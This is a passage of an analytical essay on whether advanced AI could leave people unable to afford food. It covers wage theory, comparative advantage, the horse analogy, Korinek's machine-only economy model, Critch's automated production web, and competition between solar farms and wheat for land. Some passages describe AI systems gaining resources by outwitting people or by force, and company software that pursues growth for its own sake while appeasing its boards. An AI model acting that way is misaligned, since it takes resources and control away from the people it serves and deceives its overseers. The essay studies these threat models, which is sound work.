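Trammell also describes a way for wages to fall without any fixed factor. Investors will move their money into equipment that works without people if it improves faster than equipment that makes workers more productive. A clothing company might sell its sewing machines to pay for a fully automatic line, leaving its remaining tailors with needles and thread. In one of his examples, this drives wages towards zero even though the economy has plenty of room to grow. If the equipment that workers use improved equally fast, wages would rise.

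Barnett concludes that economic theory alone cannot tell us whether full automation would raise or lower wages. In the discussion of his article, he said the conditions for very low wages seemed fairly plausible to him, and Trammell said that he might be the more pessimistic of the two because of this shift in investment. Trammell is more certain about labour's share of income. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) discusses an essay in which Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel claim that this share will go to zero.

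### Whether past automation is a guide

Wages have risen enormously over the past two centuries, despite fears that machines would ruin workers. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok bases much of his defence of human labour on this record. He points out that machines now do almost everything people did for a living in 1800, yet workers still receive 50–60% of national income.

Tabarrok's explanation is that automation creates demand for work elsewhere. When machines made food cheaper, families spent the savings on clothes and cars, and the firms that made those hired more people. Computers replaced the clerks who did sums by hand but made secretaries and engineers more productive. He adds that pay for workers of average ability rose even though population growth and better transport brought many millions of people into the same labour market, many of them cleverer.

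Unlike AI systems, those rivals took about twenty years to raise and had to eat, so they could not work for long at a wage below human subsistence. The new jobs in clothing and cars went to people because no machine could do them. AGI, as Barnett defines it, could do both the old jobs and the new ones.

Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, used the same record in a reply to Barnett. He questioned counting AI as extra labour, since it is a tool that people invest in, like other capital, and extra capital has raised wages throughout the industrial era. He expected AI to replace call centre workers soon but doctors much later, because medicine requires a licence, tolerates few mistakes and involves patients who want to see a person. Other people would move up to managing teams of AI systems, start small businesses that could never have afforded human staff, or work less.

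For wages, whether AI counts as labour or capital matters less than whether it needs people. A lorry raises a driver's pay because it is useless without a driver. A self-driving lorry is also capital, but it does not raise the driver's pay. Crawford's account is convincing for the period when AI systems still need human managers, which is also when wages rise in Korinek and Suh's model.

After that period, Crawford expects people to live mainly as owners and doubts that wages will still mean much. Barnett also expects people to live on income other than wages, so the two disagree less about the distant future than their tone suggests. Crawford finds it absurd to worry about wages in a civilization advanced enough to meet every need instantly, but such a civilization could still leave someone unfed. A person with nothing to sell would depend on owning something or on other people's help.

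### Comparative advantage

Another common reply draws on the economist David Ricardo, who showed in the early nineteenth century that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects advanced AI to kill everyone by default, illustrates this with two imaginary countries that make hot dogs and buns.

Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 of both and they do not trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45, and both end up with the same food.

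Sylvania gains by making hot dogs because it gives up only 1.5 buns for each one, while Freedonia gives up 2.25. Economists call this a comparative advantage. Tabarrok applies the same reasoning to AGI. Computing power will never be unlimited, so a system that spends an hour on one job can't spend it on another, and people should still find jobs that are not worth using a machine for.

This shows that people could find useful work, but not that the work would feed them. Machines may be a thousand times better than people at designing engines and only ten times better at sorting fruit, so a person sorts fruit. Suppose the land, energy and water needed to keep that person alive for a day would let machines produce goods worth 50, while the person produces goods worth 5. An employer gains by hiring the person at any wage below 5. But machine owners will pay up to 50 for those resources, so a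 day's upkeep costs about 50, and a wage of 5 pays for less than two and a half hours of it.

The person in this example starves even though Ricardo's rule holds throughout. The rule compares trading with not trading and assumes that both sides survive either way. Freedonia and Sylvania have their own land and could feed themselves if trade stopped. A worker who has to rent a home and buy food cannot do that, though someone with their own field could turn down the job and eat what the field grew. Yudkowsky similarly says that the arithmetic assumes everyone's labour goes on existing, in an argument about whether superintelligent machines would leave Earth any sunlight (see *Whether AI systems would choose to keep people alive*).

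In slides with the same title as his paper, Restrepo rejects a stronger version of the reply, in which AI and people each specialise completely. A very large trading partner can make every good itself. If AI made all the bread and people made all the wine, the supply of bread would keep growing while that of wine stayed the same, and eventually using AI to make wine too would become profitable. Human winemakers would then have to match the machines' price.

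Tabarrok accepts that comparative advantage guarantees work but not a living wage. He calls his case plausible and supported by history, but not a mathematical proof. One critic in the discussion of his article noted that about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished, although comparative advantage applies to them too.

The example depends on its figure of 50. If machines had no use for the land and water that a person needs, that land and water might cost only 3 a day, and a wage of 5 would be enough. If machines got their energy from deserts or from space, they could become vastly better than people at every job without starving anyone. Comparative advantage therefore cannot settle whether human work would still pay for food without an estimate of how strongly machines and people would compete for the same resources (see *How land, energy and water could move from human to machine use*).

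### What happened to horses

Horses are the usual example of workers whose labour stopped covering their upkeep. The United States had more than 20 million in the 1910s but fewer than 5 million by about 1960, after cars and tractors took over their work. A horse could still pull a plough, but the ploughing was worth less than the hay and stabling. Owners stopped breeding replacements and sent many horses to slaughter. Roughly a quarter of American cropland had grown feed for horses and mules, and farmers gradually put it to other uses.

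In a follow-up article quoted in the discussion of his first, Tabarrok gives three reasons why people should fare better:

- An engine can replace a horse almost perfectly, whereas AI and people have different strengths.
- People can use new technology and capital to become more productive, and horses cannot.
- People own the AI systems and will spend the gains on things that people make.

The first reason is a prediction about how capable AI will become, and it would fail if full AGI arrived. The second holds only while machines need people to operate them. The most important difference between people and horses is ownership. Horses owned nothing, and they could not vote, strike or go to court. Farmers who replaced horses with tractors kept the whole benefit, but people who lost their jobs to AI could hold shares in it or vote to tax it.

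Another difference is that owners decided how many horses there would be. Much of the decline came from fewer births, and the human equivalent could be smaller families, with no one going hungry. Still, the analogy shows that being useful does not guarantee a living. The differences between people and horses protect people only as long as they keep their property and political power.

The United States has between six and seven million horses today, more than when their number was lowest. Most do no farm work. People keep them for riding, racing and company, and machines have not replaced horses for those purposes.

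### Work that customers want a person to do

People might also earn a living from customers who prefer to have a person do the job. Chess programs beat every human champion and cost almost nothing to run, yet the best players still make a living because audiences want to watch people play. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs, such as priest and judge, that society reserves for people even when machines could do them. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep human labour scarce and let wages keep rising after machines could do all other work.

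Restrepo doubts that a preference for human workers would preserve many jobs. He asks whether a patient would insist on a human therapist if the alternative were a tireless team of AI specialists that knew the patient perfectly, and whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. If enough computing can make up for the lack of a human, its price limits what a human therapist can charge.

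Restrepo treats art and sport differently, because their value comes from watching humans perform. Artists and athletes would still compete with entertainment made by AI, and only a few would see their pay rise. Who those few are would depend on the culture. He remarks that Tom Brady, one of the most successful players in American football, would have been poor in Colombia.

However, human work could still pay for food even if it made up only a small share of the economy. If output grew 50-fold and people spent 2% of it on services from other people, they would be spending as much as the whole economy produces today. At present prices, that could support everyone if it were shared reasonably evenly. It would not support everyone if most of it went to a few famous singers and athletes, or if food prices had risen as fast as land rents.

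The money would also have to come from human customers. Moravec's robots buy no services, and a company that bought from machines and sold to them would have no reason to hire a singer. If the owners of machines were the only people with much to spend, everyone else's wages would depend on how much those owners wanted services such as live music, home cooking and conversation.

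## Whether an economy can run without human buyers

The argument's third premise is that the economy would carry on without human buyers, because machines and the firms that run them also use up goods. Many people first object that production would stop if nobody could afford to buy anything. They reason that if AGI left nearly everyone without wages, shoe factories would lose their customers and close, their suppliers would follow, and the AI-run economy would collapse long before anyone covered the wheat fields with solar panels.

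### The missing customers

The objection often comes with a story about Henry Ford, who supposedly paid his workers well so that they could buy his cars. Rushkoff (2025), in *When AIs become consumers*, retells the story and asks who would buy AI services, or the products of companies that use them, if hardly anyone had a job. Ford did roughly double his workers' basic pay in 1914, to $5 a day, but mainly to stop them from quitting. He had about 14,000 workers and built more than 200,000 cars that year. Even if every worker had bought one, he would have needed other people to buy more than nine in ten, so he depended on wages that other employers paid.

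*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) presents a model in which several identical firms each choose what fraction of their workers to replace with AI. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the sector. With ten such firms, for example, replacing one worker might save the employer $40,000 a year but cost the ten firms a combined $50,000 in lost profit. The employer bears only $5,000 of that loss, so it gains $35,000, although the ten firms together lose $10,000. Whatever the others do, each firm does best to keep automating, even if all of them can see that they are destroying their own market.

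Firms could therefore still impoverish their human customers despite needing them. The model is less useful for judging whether production would continue afterwards, because its basic version assumes that the firms' owners spend nothing on the sector's products, so lost wages always reduce sales.

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026), an investment memo written as if in June 2028, describes the same spiral across the whole US economy. CitriniResearch presents it as a scenario, not a prediction. Companies lay off office staff and spend part of the savings on AI. The former staff cut back, companies that sell to them lose revenue, and those companies automate more to protect their profits. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and share prices fall 38% from their peak. CitriniResearch calls the resulting output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but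 never circulates through the real economy, and notes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods.

The phrase "Ghost GDP" is misleading. Whatever a country produces is also somebody's income, so if output rises while wages fall, owners' income must be rising. Demand falls short only if the owners neither spend that income nor invest it. This can happen, and it can cause a deep recession, but in CitriniResearch's story the owners invest a great deal. Chipmakers report record revenues, and the largest technology companies spend $150–200 billion a quarter on data centres while the consumer economy shrinks.

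In one of the memo's examples, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its AI suppliers sell it four times as much, although its total spending has fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Shops and restaurants lose customers, while makers of chips and power equipment gain them.

### What firms buy from one another

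Economists separate consumption from investment. A family that buys bread is consuming, and a baker who buys an oven is investing. The baker's flour and electricity are a third category, intermediate goods, which GDP doesn't count separately because the price of the bread already includes them.

Consumer spending is around 70% of US GDP, so a sudden loss of wages would be a disaster for most American firms. But firms already buy a lot from one another. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, sorted US spending in mid-2018 by who absorbed the goods. He counted consumption (68% of GDP) as human absorption, investment (18%) as machine absorption, and government spending (17%) as shared. The figures total more than 100% because the United States imports more than it exports.

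Korinek considered the 18% a severe underestimate, because most of what machines use, such as the electricity that runs a server, counts as an intermediate good. However, about a fifth of American investment goes into housing, which serves people directly, and most of the rest serves them indirectly. A baker's oven, for example, would be scrap if nobody bought bread.

The Darden School of Business reported Korinek's estimate that the machine side of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human side had almost stagnated. Prices explain part of the difference. People spend much of their money on things that take human work, such as haircuts and nursing, while computing equipment keeps getting cheaper, so the same money buys more for machines each year. The estimate does not show that the machine side could run without the human side.

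Spending on AI has since grown much larger. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. That is about the rate of spending CitriniResearch imagined, and equals a little over 2% of US GDP, although the companies spend some of it abroad. It shows that firms will buy machines on this scale years before they know whether customers will pay for the results, and that these purchases can grow much faster than consumption.

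It does not show that the purchases could continue without consumers. The four companies get their money largely from advertising, online shopping and computing services, whose buyers are people or firms that sell to people. Investors also expect to get their money back from these customers. If the customers disappeared tomorrow, most of the building would stop.

A machine-only economy would need investment that no longer relied on consumers. This is possible in accounting terms. For example, a fleet of robots might produce 100 units of power, parts and new robots in a year, using 60 to keep itself running and 40 to expand. All the output is used, and the fleet is larger the next year. If separate companies owned the robots, each would earn revenue by selling to the others.

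Rushkoff describes a similar arrangement in which AI systems are the customers. They would earn digital currency by doing jobs for companies and spend it on the energy, memory, network access and processing power needed to do more jobs. He doubts this will happen, but thinks that if it did, it might even free people to produce food and housing for one another. People could do that only if the machines left them enough land and energy, and Rushkoff himself expects competition for energy.

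### Who the machines would be working for

The fleet of robots explains who would buy the output, but not why anyone would want such a fleet. A steel mill is worth building today because the steel ends up in cars and kitchens. If nobody ever consumed anything, investors would seem to have no reason to invest.

In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders want a comfortable retirement, and its product helps a mother drive her child to football practice. The company then replaces its staff with robots and its chief executive with software, and an automated fund buys its shares. Eventually the company makes batteries only for lorries that carry raw materials between other automated companies. Each change makes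 business sense, but the company ends up benefiting nobody.

Alexander also describes the smallest possible version, in which one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They trade with each other and expand for ever, whether or not anyone else wants steel or robots.

He then objects to his own idea. The first companies sold to people, later ones sold to companies that sold to people, and so on. People also supplied the original money, so they should still be the final owners however many funds lie in between. A rich person could pay for a closed loop of steel and robots but would get nothing out of it, so such loops should form only by accident.

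Alexander's example of an accident is two pricing programs that reacted to each other until they priced a book on fly genetics at more than $20 million. No human wanted that price. The example shows that programs can drive each other to absurd results, but because nobody paid the price, it doesn't show that they could sustain any production.

He also suggests that purpose might be lost gradually. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the people it serves, and each layer serves the next slightly imperfectly, the mine could end up doing something that no person wants. For example, if each layer kept 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would remain after a hundred layers.

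Third, people might deliberately create an organisation with goals of its own. Alexander imagines a wealthy philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support research in mathematics. He expects such organisations to have little influence because they would control little money, perhaps 0.1% of the total.

That share could grow, because an automated fund could reinvest all its income, while people spend part of theirs on living. If the fund's wealth grew by 10% a year and everyone else's by 8%, the fund would take about 375 years to go from owning 0.1% of all wealth to owning half. In a faster economy, where the fund's wealth grew by 20% and everyone else's by 10%, it would take about 80 years. In either case, human owners would have a long time to react, provided they kept control of their own companies and of the law.

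### Korinek's model

Korinek's 2018 model expresses the idea of a machine-only economy mathematically. It treats people and machines alike, as entities that absorb resources, supply work, and multiply or die out depending on how much they absorb, whereas ordinary economics treats people as consumers and machines as investment goods. The subsistence need, s, is the amount each person or machine must absorb for the population to hold steady.

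In the simplest version, the economy produces a single good that serves as both food and spare parts. Output is

Y = Tᵅ (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

Here T is a fixed factor such as land. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivities, or the amount of work each person or machine does. The exponent α is the share of output paid to landowners as rent. The formula adds the work of people and machines together, so machines can replace people completely.

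The numbers of people and machines grow until output just covers everybody's subsistence. How many there are of each by then depends on who collects the rent.

#### An example with numbers

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Korinek. There is 1 unit of land, and rent takes a third of output. A person does 1 unit of work and needs 1 unit of output to live. A machine also needs 1 unit, for power and repairs, but does either 3 or 30 units of work. One "person" in the table could stand for a billion people.

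| | No machines | Each machine does 3 units of work | Each machine does 30 units of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| People own the land | 1 person | 2 people and 2 machines | About 138 people and 262 machines |
| Machines own the land | – | 9 machines and no people | 900 machines and no people |

Without machines, one person does 1 unit of work and produces the 1 unit of output they need. Two-thirds of this output is their wage and one-third is rent on their land.

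With machines that do 3 units of work each, landowners keep adding machines until the last one produces only enough to cover its upkeep. Adding a machine when the economy already does N units of work raises output by

⅔ × 3 ÷ N^(1/3)

This equals the upkeep of 1 when N is 8. Output is then 8^(2/3), or 4, which is enough for a combined total of four people and machines. Two people and two machines supply exactly 8 units of work.

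A human wage in this economy is a third of subsistence. Together, the two people earn two-thirds of a unit in wages and receive 1⅓ units in rent, which add up to the 2 units they need. With the more productive machines, a wage covers a thirtieth of subsistence and rent pays for nearly everything.

If the machines own the land, the rent pays for more machines. Nine machines do 27 units of work and produce 27^(2/3) = 9 units of output, just enough to meet their own needs. Someone could still find work, but the wage would be two-ninths of what a person needs to survive.

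The two rows of the table have the same technology and differ only in who owns the land. In the second row, the machines use everything they make, so there is no shortage of buyers. Korinek concludes that machines can produce solely for machines and calls it a fallacy that "humans are necessary to provide demand for goods".

#### How much people would need to own

The upper row may overstate how harsh life would be, because the model lets the population grow until everyone is at subsistence. People in rich countries have had fewer children as they became richer. If the population stayed at one person who owned all the land, that person would receive about 1.7 times subsistence with the weaker machines and about 133 times with the stronger ones.

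People could survive on the rent from part of the land while machines owned the rest. Supporting one person would take about 30% of the land with the weaker machines, but only about a third of 1% with the stronger ones, because each hectare would earn much more rent.

This result relies on the model having only one good, so rent comes in a form that people can eat. In reality, if machines made land expensive, food would become expensive too, and the same share of the land would feed fewer people. How many fewer depends on how strongly farms and machines compete for land (see *How land, energy and water could move from human to machine use*).

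### When people survive in the model

Korinek also considers an economy with many goods in which machines keep getting more productive. He states that the marginal product of human labour, and the number of people, would both fall towards zero unless at least one of three conditions held:

- People own everything, and AI systems have no property rights.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed factors needed to produce human goods.
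- Human labour remains essential to producing something that machines cannot do without.

Korinek calls this the "Iron Law of Population/Law of Iron Population", a pun on the nineteenth-century theory that wages always return to subsistence.

The first condition does not require machines to be slaves. Korinek notes that the outcome in the upper row would be the same if machines were "emancipated but broke", meaning that they owned only themselves and competition held their pay down to the cost of their upkeep. Legal personhood for robots would therefore not be enough to ruin people in Critch and Tsimerman's story. The robots would also need to acquire land or other scarce property, which is difficult if their pay leaves them nothing to save.

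In another set of slides, Korinek lists ways AI systems might gain resources. Someone could give them property at the start, or they could accumulate it by being more productive or more patient than people. A patient owner saves income that others would spend and can buy them out over time. AI systems could also gain resources outside the market, by outwitting people or by force. Computer viruses already use other people's electricity and processing power without paying, and they don't need to be conscious to do so.

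The first condition looks stricter than the example suggests, because the proposition requires people to own everything, while people in the example survive with a third of 1% of the land. The two are consistent if machines that can own property eventually acquire all of it. Korinek's mention of patience suggests that they would, but he gives no proof in the slides. If people held land that they could not sell or lose, the example suggests that they might survive while owning far less than everything.

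The second condition would hold if machines used only resources that people do not need. It is hard to meet because it covers every input in fixed supply that goes into human goods. A machine economy that used no farmland but took the fresh water needed to irrigate it would not meet the condition.

The third condition holds today because machines still need human repair crews, but it protects only the workers machines need and the people those workers support.

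### What the model leaves out

Korinek presented this model in conference slides, not a published paper, and the slides give the propositions without their proofs. They state a possibility clearly, but other economists have had little to check.

The model has no government, so it includes no voting, taxes or laws against selling farmland to machines. Korinek discusses policies alongside the model, which are covered in *Whether ownership and public income would keep people fed*.

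It also does not show what AI systems want. Korinek models machines as if they maximized their own growth, because entities that absorb resources and multiply behave that way in this kind of model. A real AI system might have no interest in owning land, or might give its share away. The machines could also be companies. Korinek suggests that large technology firms already resemble such entities, since they absorb resources, accumulate wealth and give their shareholders limited control. If so, a company that reinvested its profits for ever and ignored its owners would be enough for the case in the second row of the table, even if no robot owned land.

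The example also compares only finished economies and does not describe the transition between them. That transition could include a slump like the one in CitriniResearch's memo, with bankrupt firms, unfinished data centres and angry voters. The missing-buyers objection is much stronger during the transition, because machines cannot replace human customers until they can make most of what machines need, and firms that depended on consumers might fail before then. A slump could delay automation or prompt governments to intervene.

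Finally, the model shows that production could continue without human buyers, but it cannot show whether production could continue without human workers, because it assumes that machines can do all the work. Finding out whether the third condition could fail requires looking at actual industries.

### Industries that could supply one another

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch asked which industries would have to be automated for companies to sustain one another without human workers or customers. He listed materials, real estate, construction, utilities and what he calls precision manufacturing, meaning factories whose robots can build almost anything. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, added freight and logistics.

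Critch calls the resulting network a production web. The table shows what the companies in it might trade.

| Industry | What it could supply to the others | What it would need from them |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Metals, silicon, chemicals | Mining machines, electricity, transport |
| Real estate | Sites for mines, factories and power stations | Buildings and computing |
| Construction | Factories, roads, power stations | Sites, steel, concrete, building robots |
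| Utilities | Electricity and water | Turbines, solar panels, cables, pumps |
| Precision manufacturing | Robots, chips, tools, spare parts | Refined materials, electricity, a factory |
| Freight and logistics | Deliveries between all of them | Vehicles, roads, fuel or electricity |

Farming, medicine, schools and entertainment are absent from the table because machines don't need them. If these industries closed, the companies in the table would lose some sales but none of their supplies. Critch and Russell therefore say that such companies would have no "production- or consumption-driven incentive" to protect human well-being, though a rule or an owner might still make them do so.

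The list is short because its categories are broad. "Materials" covers thousands of products, from copper wire to the ultrapure chemicals that clean silicon wafers, and "precision manufacturing" has to include chip plants and the machines that equip them. Leaving out a single essential part would break the loop, although a stockpile could hide the gap for years. The web would then have to keep buying that part from people, and Korinek's third condition would hold for whoever made it.

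Critch and Russell compare the web to algal blooms, which live on sunlight and materials in the sea and sometimes produce toxins that harm swimmers and other sea life. Algae show that a system can sustain itself without people and still harm them. But each algal cell contains all the machinery it needs to copy itself, whereas a robot needs parts from all over the web, so the comparison does not show that a self-sufficient industry would be easy to build.

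### What would have to be automated first

In Critch's main story, management jobs are automated first. Software that analyses a company's cash flow and correspondence learns to manage its staff, and firms that do not use it fall behind. Automated companies negotiate faster, so they prefer to deal with one another. One of them then develops software that can do engineering, including improving the management software. Within a few years, robots and software replace all the workers at most of these companies, and the workers receive generous retirement packages.

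In Critch's second version of the story, companies automate engineers before managers. In a third, banks automate to keep up with the companies' payments, whereas in the first the companies had abandoned banks for digital currencies. All three versions end the same way, because whichever firm automates the next step gains a competitive advantage. Critch calls this kind of process "agent-agnostic", meaning that it does not depend on who carries out each step, so persuading one company or bank to hold back would accomplish little.

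A much faster version begins with programs that run themselves as businesses and earn a digital currency. About a year later, they start covering the Earth with factories that each build five more factories a day. At that rate, one factory would become about 280,000 in a week, if materials and power could keep pace. Critch takes no position on how fast this could really happen.

The order in which office jobs are automated may matter little, but the physical jobs have to be automated too. Management and engineering software would speed up the work in the table, but robots would still have to dig the ore, build the power stations, repair the pumps and make the tools that make chips. Critch's story covers all of this in a sentence or two. Repetitive work in mines and warehouses is likely to be automated first and awkward repairs last, and the web would need people until robots could do those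 repairs too.

People in the story still have money at this stage. The web sells them a great variety of cheap goods, and average living standards rise in Critch and Russell's version. Machines build up trade among themselves while people are still buying, until the machines no longer need human customers.

Critch also offers an answer to Alexander's puzzle about who would want such an economy. The companies' software learned its aims by imitating successful businesses, so it pursues something like production, profit, size or market share for its own sake. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. If the software instead did what shareholders wanted, the companies could be just as automated and trade just as much with one another, but they would pay out their profits, which shareholders could spend on food.

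## How land, energy and water could move from human to machine use

A landowner who can lease a field to a wheat farmer or a solar company will usually take the higher offer. A gas supplier does the same when a fertiliser plant and a power station both want its gas. Whoever earns more from a hectare, a kilowatt-hour or a cubic metre of water can pay more for it, and everyone else has to match the price or do without. The argument's fourth premise is that these inputs would earn more in machine use than in farming, so they would gradually move to machine use through individual sales.

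Food could then become more expensive while most other goods became cheaper. Suppose that land, energy and water make up 20% of the cost of a loaf and 2% of the cost of a phone, with labour and equipment making up the rest. Suppose also that AI cut the cost of labour and equipment by 90%, while competition raised the price of land, energy and water tenfold. The loaf would then cost about twice as much and the phone 70% less, so average prices might well fall while people struggled to buy bread.

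Kulveit and colleagues suggest two ways people could lose necessities in a rich economy. One is outbidding of this kind, where a wheat field disappears because somebody pays more for the land. The other is the decay of supply chains whose customers have too little money to keep them going, in which case the field disappears because nobody pays for the wheat.

### Supply chains that lose their customers

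A wheat farm depends on firms that make fertiliser and breed seed, fresh food needs cold storage, and towns need water treatment. These suppliers, like a factory that makes insulin, have fixed costs that a few buyers cannot cover.

Suppose a water treatment plant costs $10 million a year to run, however much water it sells. With 100,000 paying households, each pays $100 a year. If 60,000 of them lose their income and stop paying, the other 40,000 have to pay $250 each. Some of them cannot afford $250, so the bill rises again for the rest. The plant may close even though thousands of households could still have paid the original $100.

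Detroit has been through a mild version of this. Its population fell from about 1.85 million in 1950 to under 700,000, and the people who stayed had to maintain pipes laid for a much bigger city. In 2014 the city cut off water to tens of thousands of households over unpaid bills. The water system kept running, and a regional authority now runs the main pipes and helps fund assistance for poorer customers.

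Kulveit and colleagues expect the decay to be gradual and uneven. Goods that take a lot of resources to produce would become more expensive first, and some necessities would later become unavailable. Thinking might be very cheap at the same time, so a person could have plenty of AI company and entertainment in virtual worlds but be unable to get fresh vegetables.

Some parts of the supply chain would survive because machines need them too. Companies would still maintain power lines, railways and ports. Many data centres buy treated drinking water for cooling, so they could help keep some waterworks open. Machines don't need seed breeding, however, and this is a particular weakness because breeders have to keep producing resistant varieties as crop diseases evolve. Farmers can replant wheat seed saved from their harvest, but saved seed from hybrid maize yields much less.

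Food is also among the last things people stop buying. A household that loses half its income gives up restaurants and holidays long before bread, so food suppliers would keep most of their customers until incomes had fallen very far. AI could also lower fixed costs by running a water treatment works or a seed company with hardly any staff. The supply of essentials therefore seems likely to decay late, and a modest income from the state could prevent this if people received it before the suppliers closed.

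### A hectare of wheat and a hectare of solar panels

Outbidding is easier to put into numbers. USDA's *WASDE* (2026), a monthly set of crop estimates, puts the American wheat yield for 2025/26 at about 53.3 bushels an acre, or about 3.6 tonnes a hectare. At the $5.00 a bushel forecast in USDA Economic Research Service's *Wheat Outlook* (2025), a hectare of wheat brings in about $660.

FAO's *Food Outlook* (2025) puts average wheat consumption at 66.4 kg per person per year, so one hectare supplies the wheat for about 54 people. Those people get most of their calories from other foods. If people ate only wheat, each would need about 225 kg a year to get 2,100 calories a day, and one hectare would feed about 16 people.

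Our World in Data's *Putting solar panels on land used for biofuels would produce enough electricity* (2026) assumes that a hectare of solar panels yields 1,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. But Ag Data News' *Should Farmers Plant Solar Panels or Corn?* reports that the Wapello plant in Iowa generates 218,900 MWh a year on 1,000 acres, 900 of which used to grow crops. That is about 600 MWh per hectare of lost cropland.

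In the table, this electricity is worth $32 per MWh, the average market value of American solar power in 2024, and its cost is $60 per MWh, the average before tax credits. Both figures come from *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025).

| One hectare for a year | Wheat | Solar, at the Iowa plant's yield | Solar, at Our World in Data's yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 3.6 tonnes | 600 MWh | 1,000 MWh |
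| What it could keep going | 16 people on wheat alone | About 98 H100 chips | About 163 H100 chips |
| Revenue | $660 | $19,200 | $32,000 |
| Cost before tax credits | – | $36,000 | $60,000 |

Solar panels on the land that feeds one person on wheat could power six to ten H100 chips, with batteries for the night. The panels bring in 29 to 48 times as much revenue as the wheat, but based on these averages they lose money without a subsidy.

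Ag Data News finds the same pattern for maize, using its own estimates of costs and prices. In 2024 an acre of Iowa maize made a profit of $170, while an acre of solar panels would have lost $5,103 without subsidies. A tax credit of $27.50 per MWh turned that loss into a profit of $1,580, but a 25% fall in the electricity price would have eliminated that profit. Solar panels themselves tend to lower the price because they all generate at midday. In California, where solar supplies about 30% of the power, Seel and colleagues found that solar power was worth only $18 per MWh.

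The rents companies offer for land are a better guide than revenue to how land will be used. Clean Grid Alliance's *Wisconsin Solar and Agriculture* (2025), a fact sheet from a group that promotes clean energy, gives average rents of $850 an acre for solar and $259 for irrigated cropland. A British farmer quoted in Energy Monitor's *Sun Power, Profits for Farmers* said solar rents of more than £1,000 an acre could make crops "look ridiculous". The gap between solar and crops depends heavily on the price of energy. Carbon Commentary's *Which is better* (2022) calculated that converting a British wheat field to solar usually saves about five times as much on imported gas as it costs in imported grain, and that it saved 33 times as much during the 2022 gas crisis.

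A solar farm can outbid a wheat farmer for land even if its profit on electricity is thin. At 600 MWh a hectare, each dollar of profit per MWh is worth $600 a hectare, nearly as much as the entire wheat crop sells for. PV Tech's *North American solar PPA prices climb to US$61.67/MWh* reports contract prices that would cover the $60 cost and leave $1.67 per MWh, or about $1,000 a hectare.

An H100 AI chip uses about 6 MWh of electricity a year, which costs roughly $200 at $32 per MWh. The chip itself costs tens of thousands of dollars, so its owner could pay several times as much for power and still make money.

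If a wheat field next to a power line were worth $10 per MWh more to a solar company than a remote desert, the company could pay $6,000 a hectare for it. A farmer could match that only if wheat sold for about ten times its present price. A year's calories from wheat would then cost a person about $420 instead of $41. A family in a rich country could afford that, but someone living on $2 a day would spend more than half their income on grain.

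Losing a few fields near power lines would not raise the price of wheat tenfold, because farmers elsewhere would keep growing it. Even at Wisconsin's solar rents, the land needed to grow one person's calories would cost only about 36 cents a day. Food would become unaffordable only if demand for land from machines were so great that even the most remote farms received high offers.

### How much farmland machines would need

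Our World in Data calculates that solar panels on 32 million hectares would generate about 32,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, slightly more than the 31,000 TWh the world generated in 2024. The world had 1.57 billion hectares of cropland in 2023, according to FAO figures in Miller Magazine's *Global grain output under pressure, trade dependence deepens*. Solar panels could therefore supply all of today's electricity from an area equal to about 2% of cropland.

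A research team led by Aarhus University estimated a slightly higher figure, 38 million hectares, according to pv magazine's *Solar may cover the world's electricity demand with 0.3% of its land area* (2023). That equals 2.4% of cropland, or about 3.3% at the Iowa plant's yield. The share would be much higher in crowded northern countries, which have less land per person and little sun in winter.

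The time it would take for panels to displace a given share of cropland depends on how fast demand grows. If demand has to multiply by M and grows at a rate g each year, the number of years is

years = ln M ÷ ln(1 + g)

The table uses Our World in Data's yield and assumes the worst case for farmers, in which every panel goes on cropland.

| Share of cropland under panels | Electricity demand, compared with 2024 | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
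|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 times | 55 | 6 |
| 50% | 25 times | 109 | 12 |
| 100% | 51 times | 133 | 15 |

With the Iowa plant's yield, each date would come about 17 years sooner at 3% growth and two years sooner at 30%. World electricity demand has recently grown by about 3–4% a year. Solar generation has grown by nearly 30% a year from a small base, but total electricity demand has never grown that fast for long. At 18% a year, the rate the economy reaches in one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, panels would cover a tenth of cropland in about ten years.

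Solar panels can also go on rooftops, on water and in deserts. The World Economic Forum (2021) reported a study that found panels on half of the world's rooftops could meet its yearly electricity needs. pv magazine's *Assessing the area intensity of PV* (2023) estimates that floating panels on Indonesia's calm inland sea could supply all the solar energy that a rich world without fossil fuels would need. Science Feedback's *Will solar panels overrun farmland?* points out that the largest solar farms tend to be in deserts. Data centres could move there to be near them. Nuclear plants would need far less land than panels.

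At ordinary growth rates, this other land would protect farms for many decades. The Sahara covers about 920 million hectares, enough to generate about 30 times today's electricity at the same yield. If panels filled the whole Sahara before taking any cropland, they would reach the 10% mark after 120 years at 3% growth instead of 55. At 30% growth, the delay would be only about seven years. The premise about land therefore depends on the economy growing explosively, even after it has used up the easy sites.

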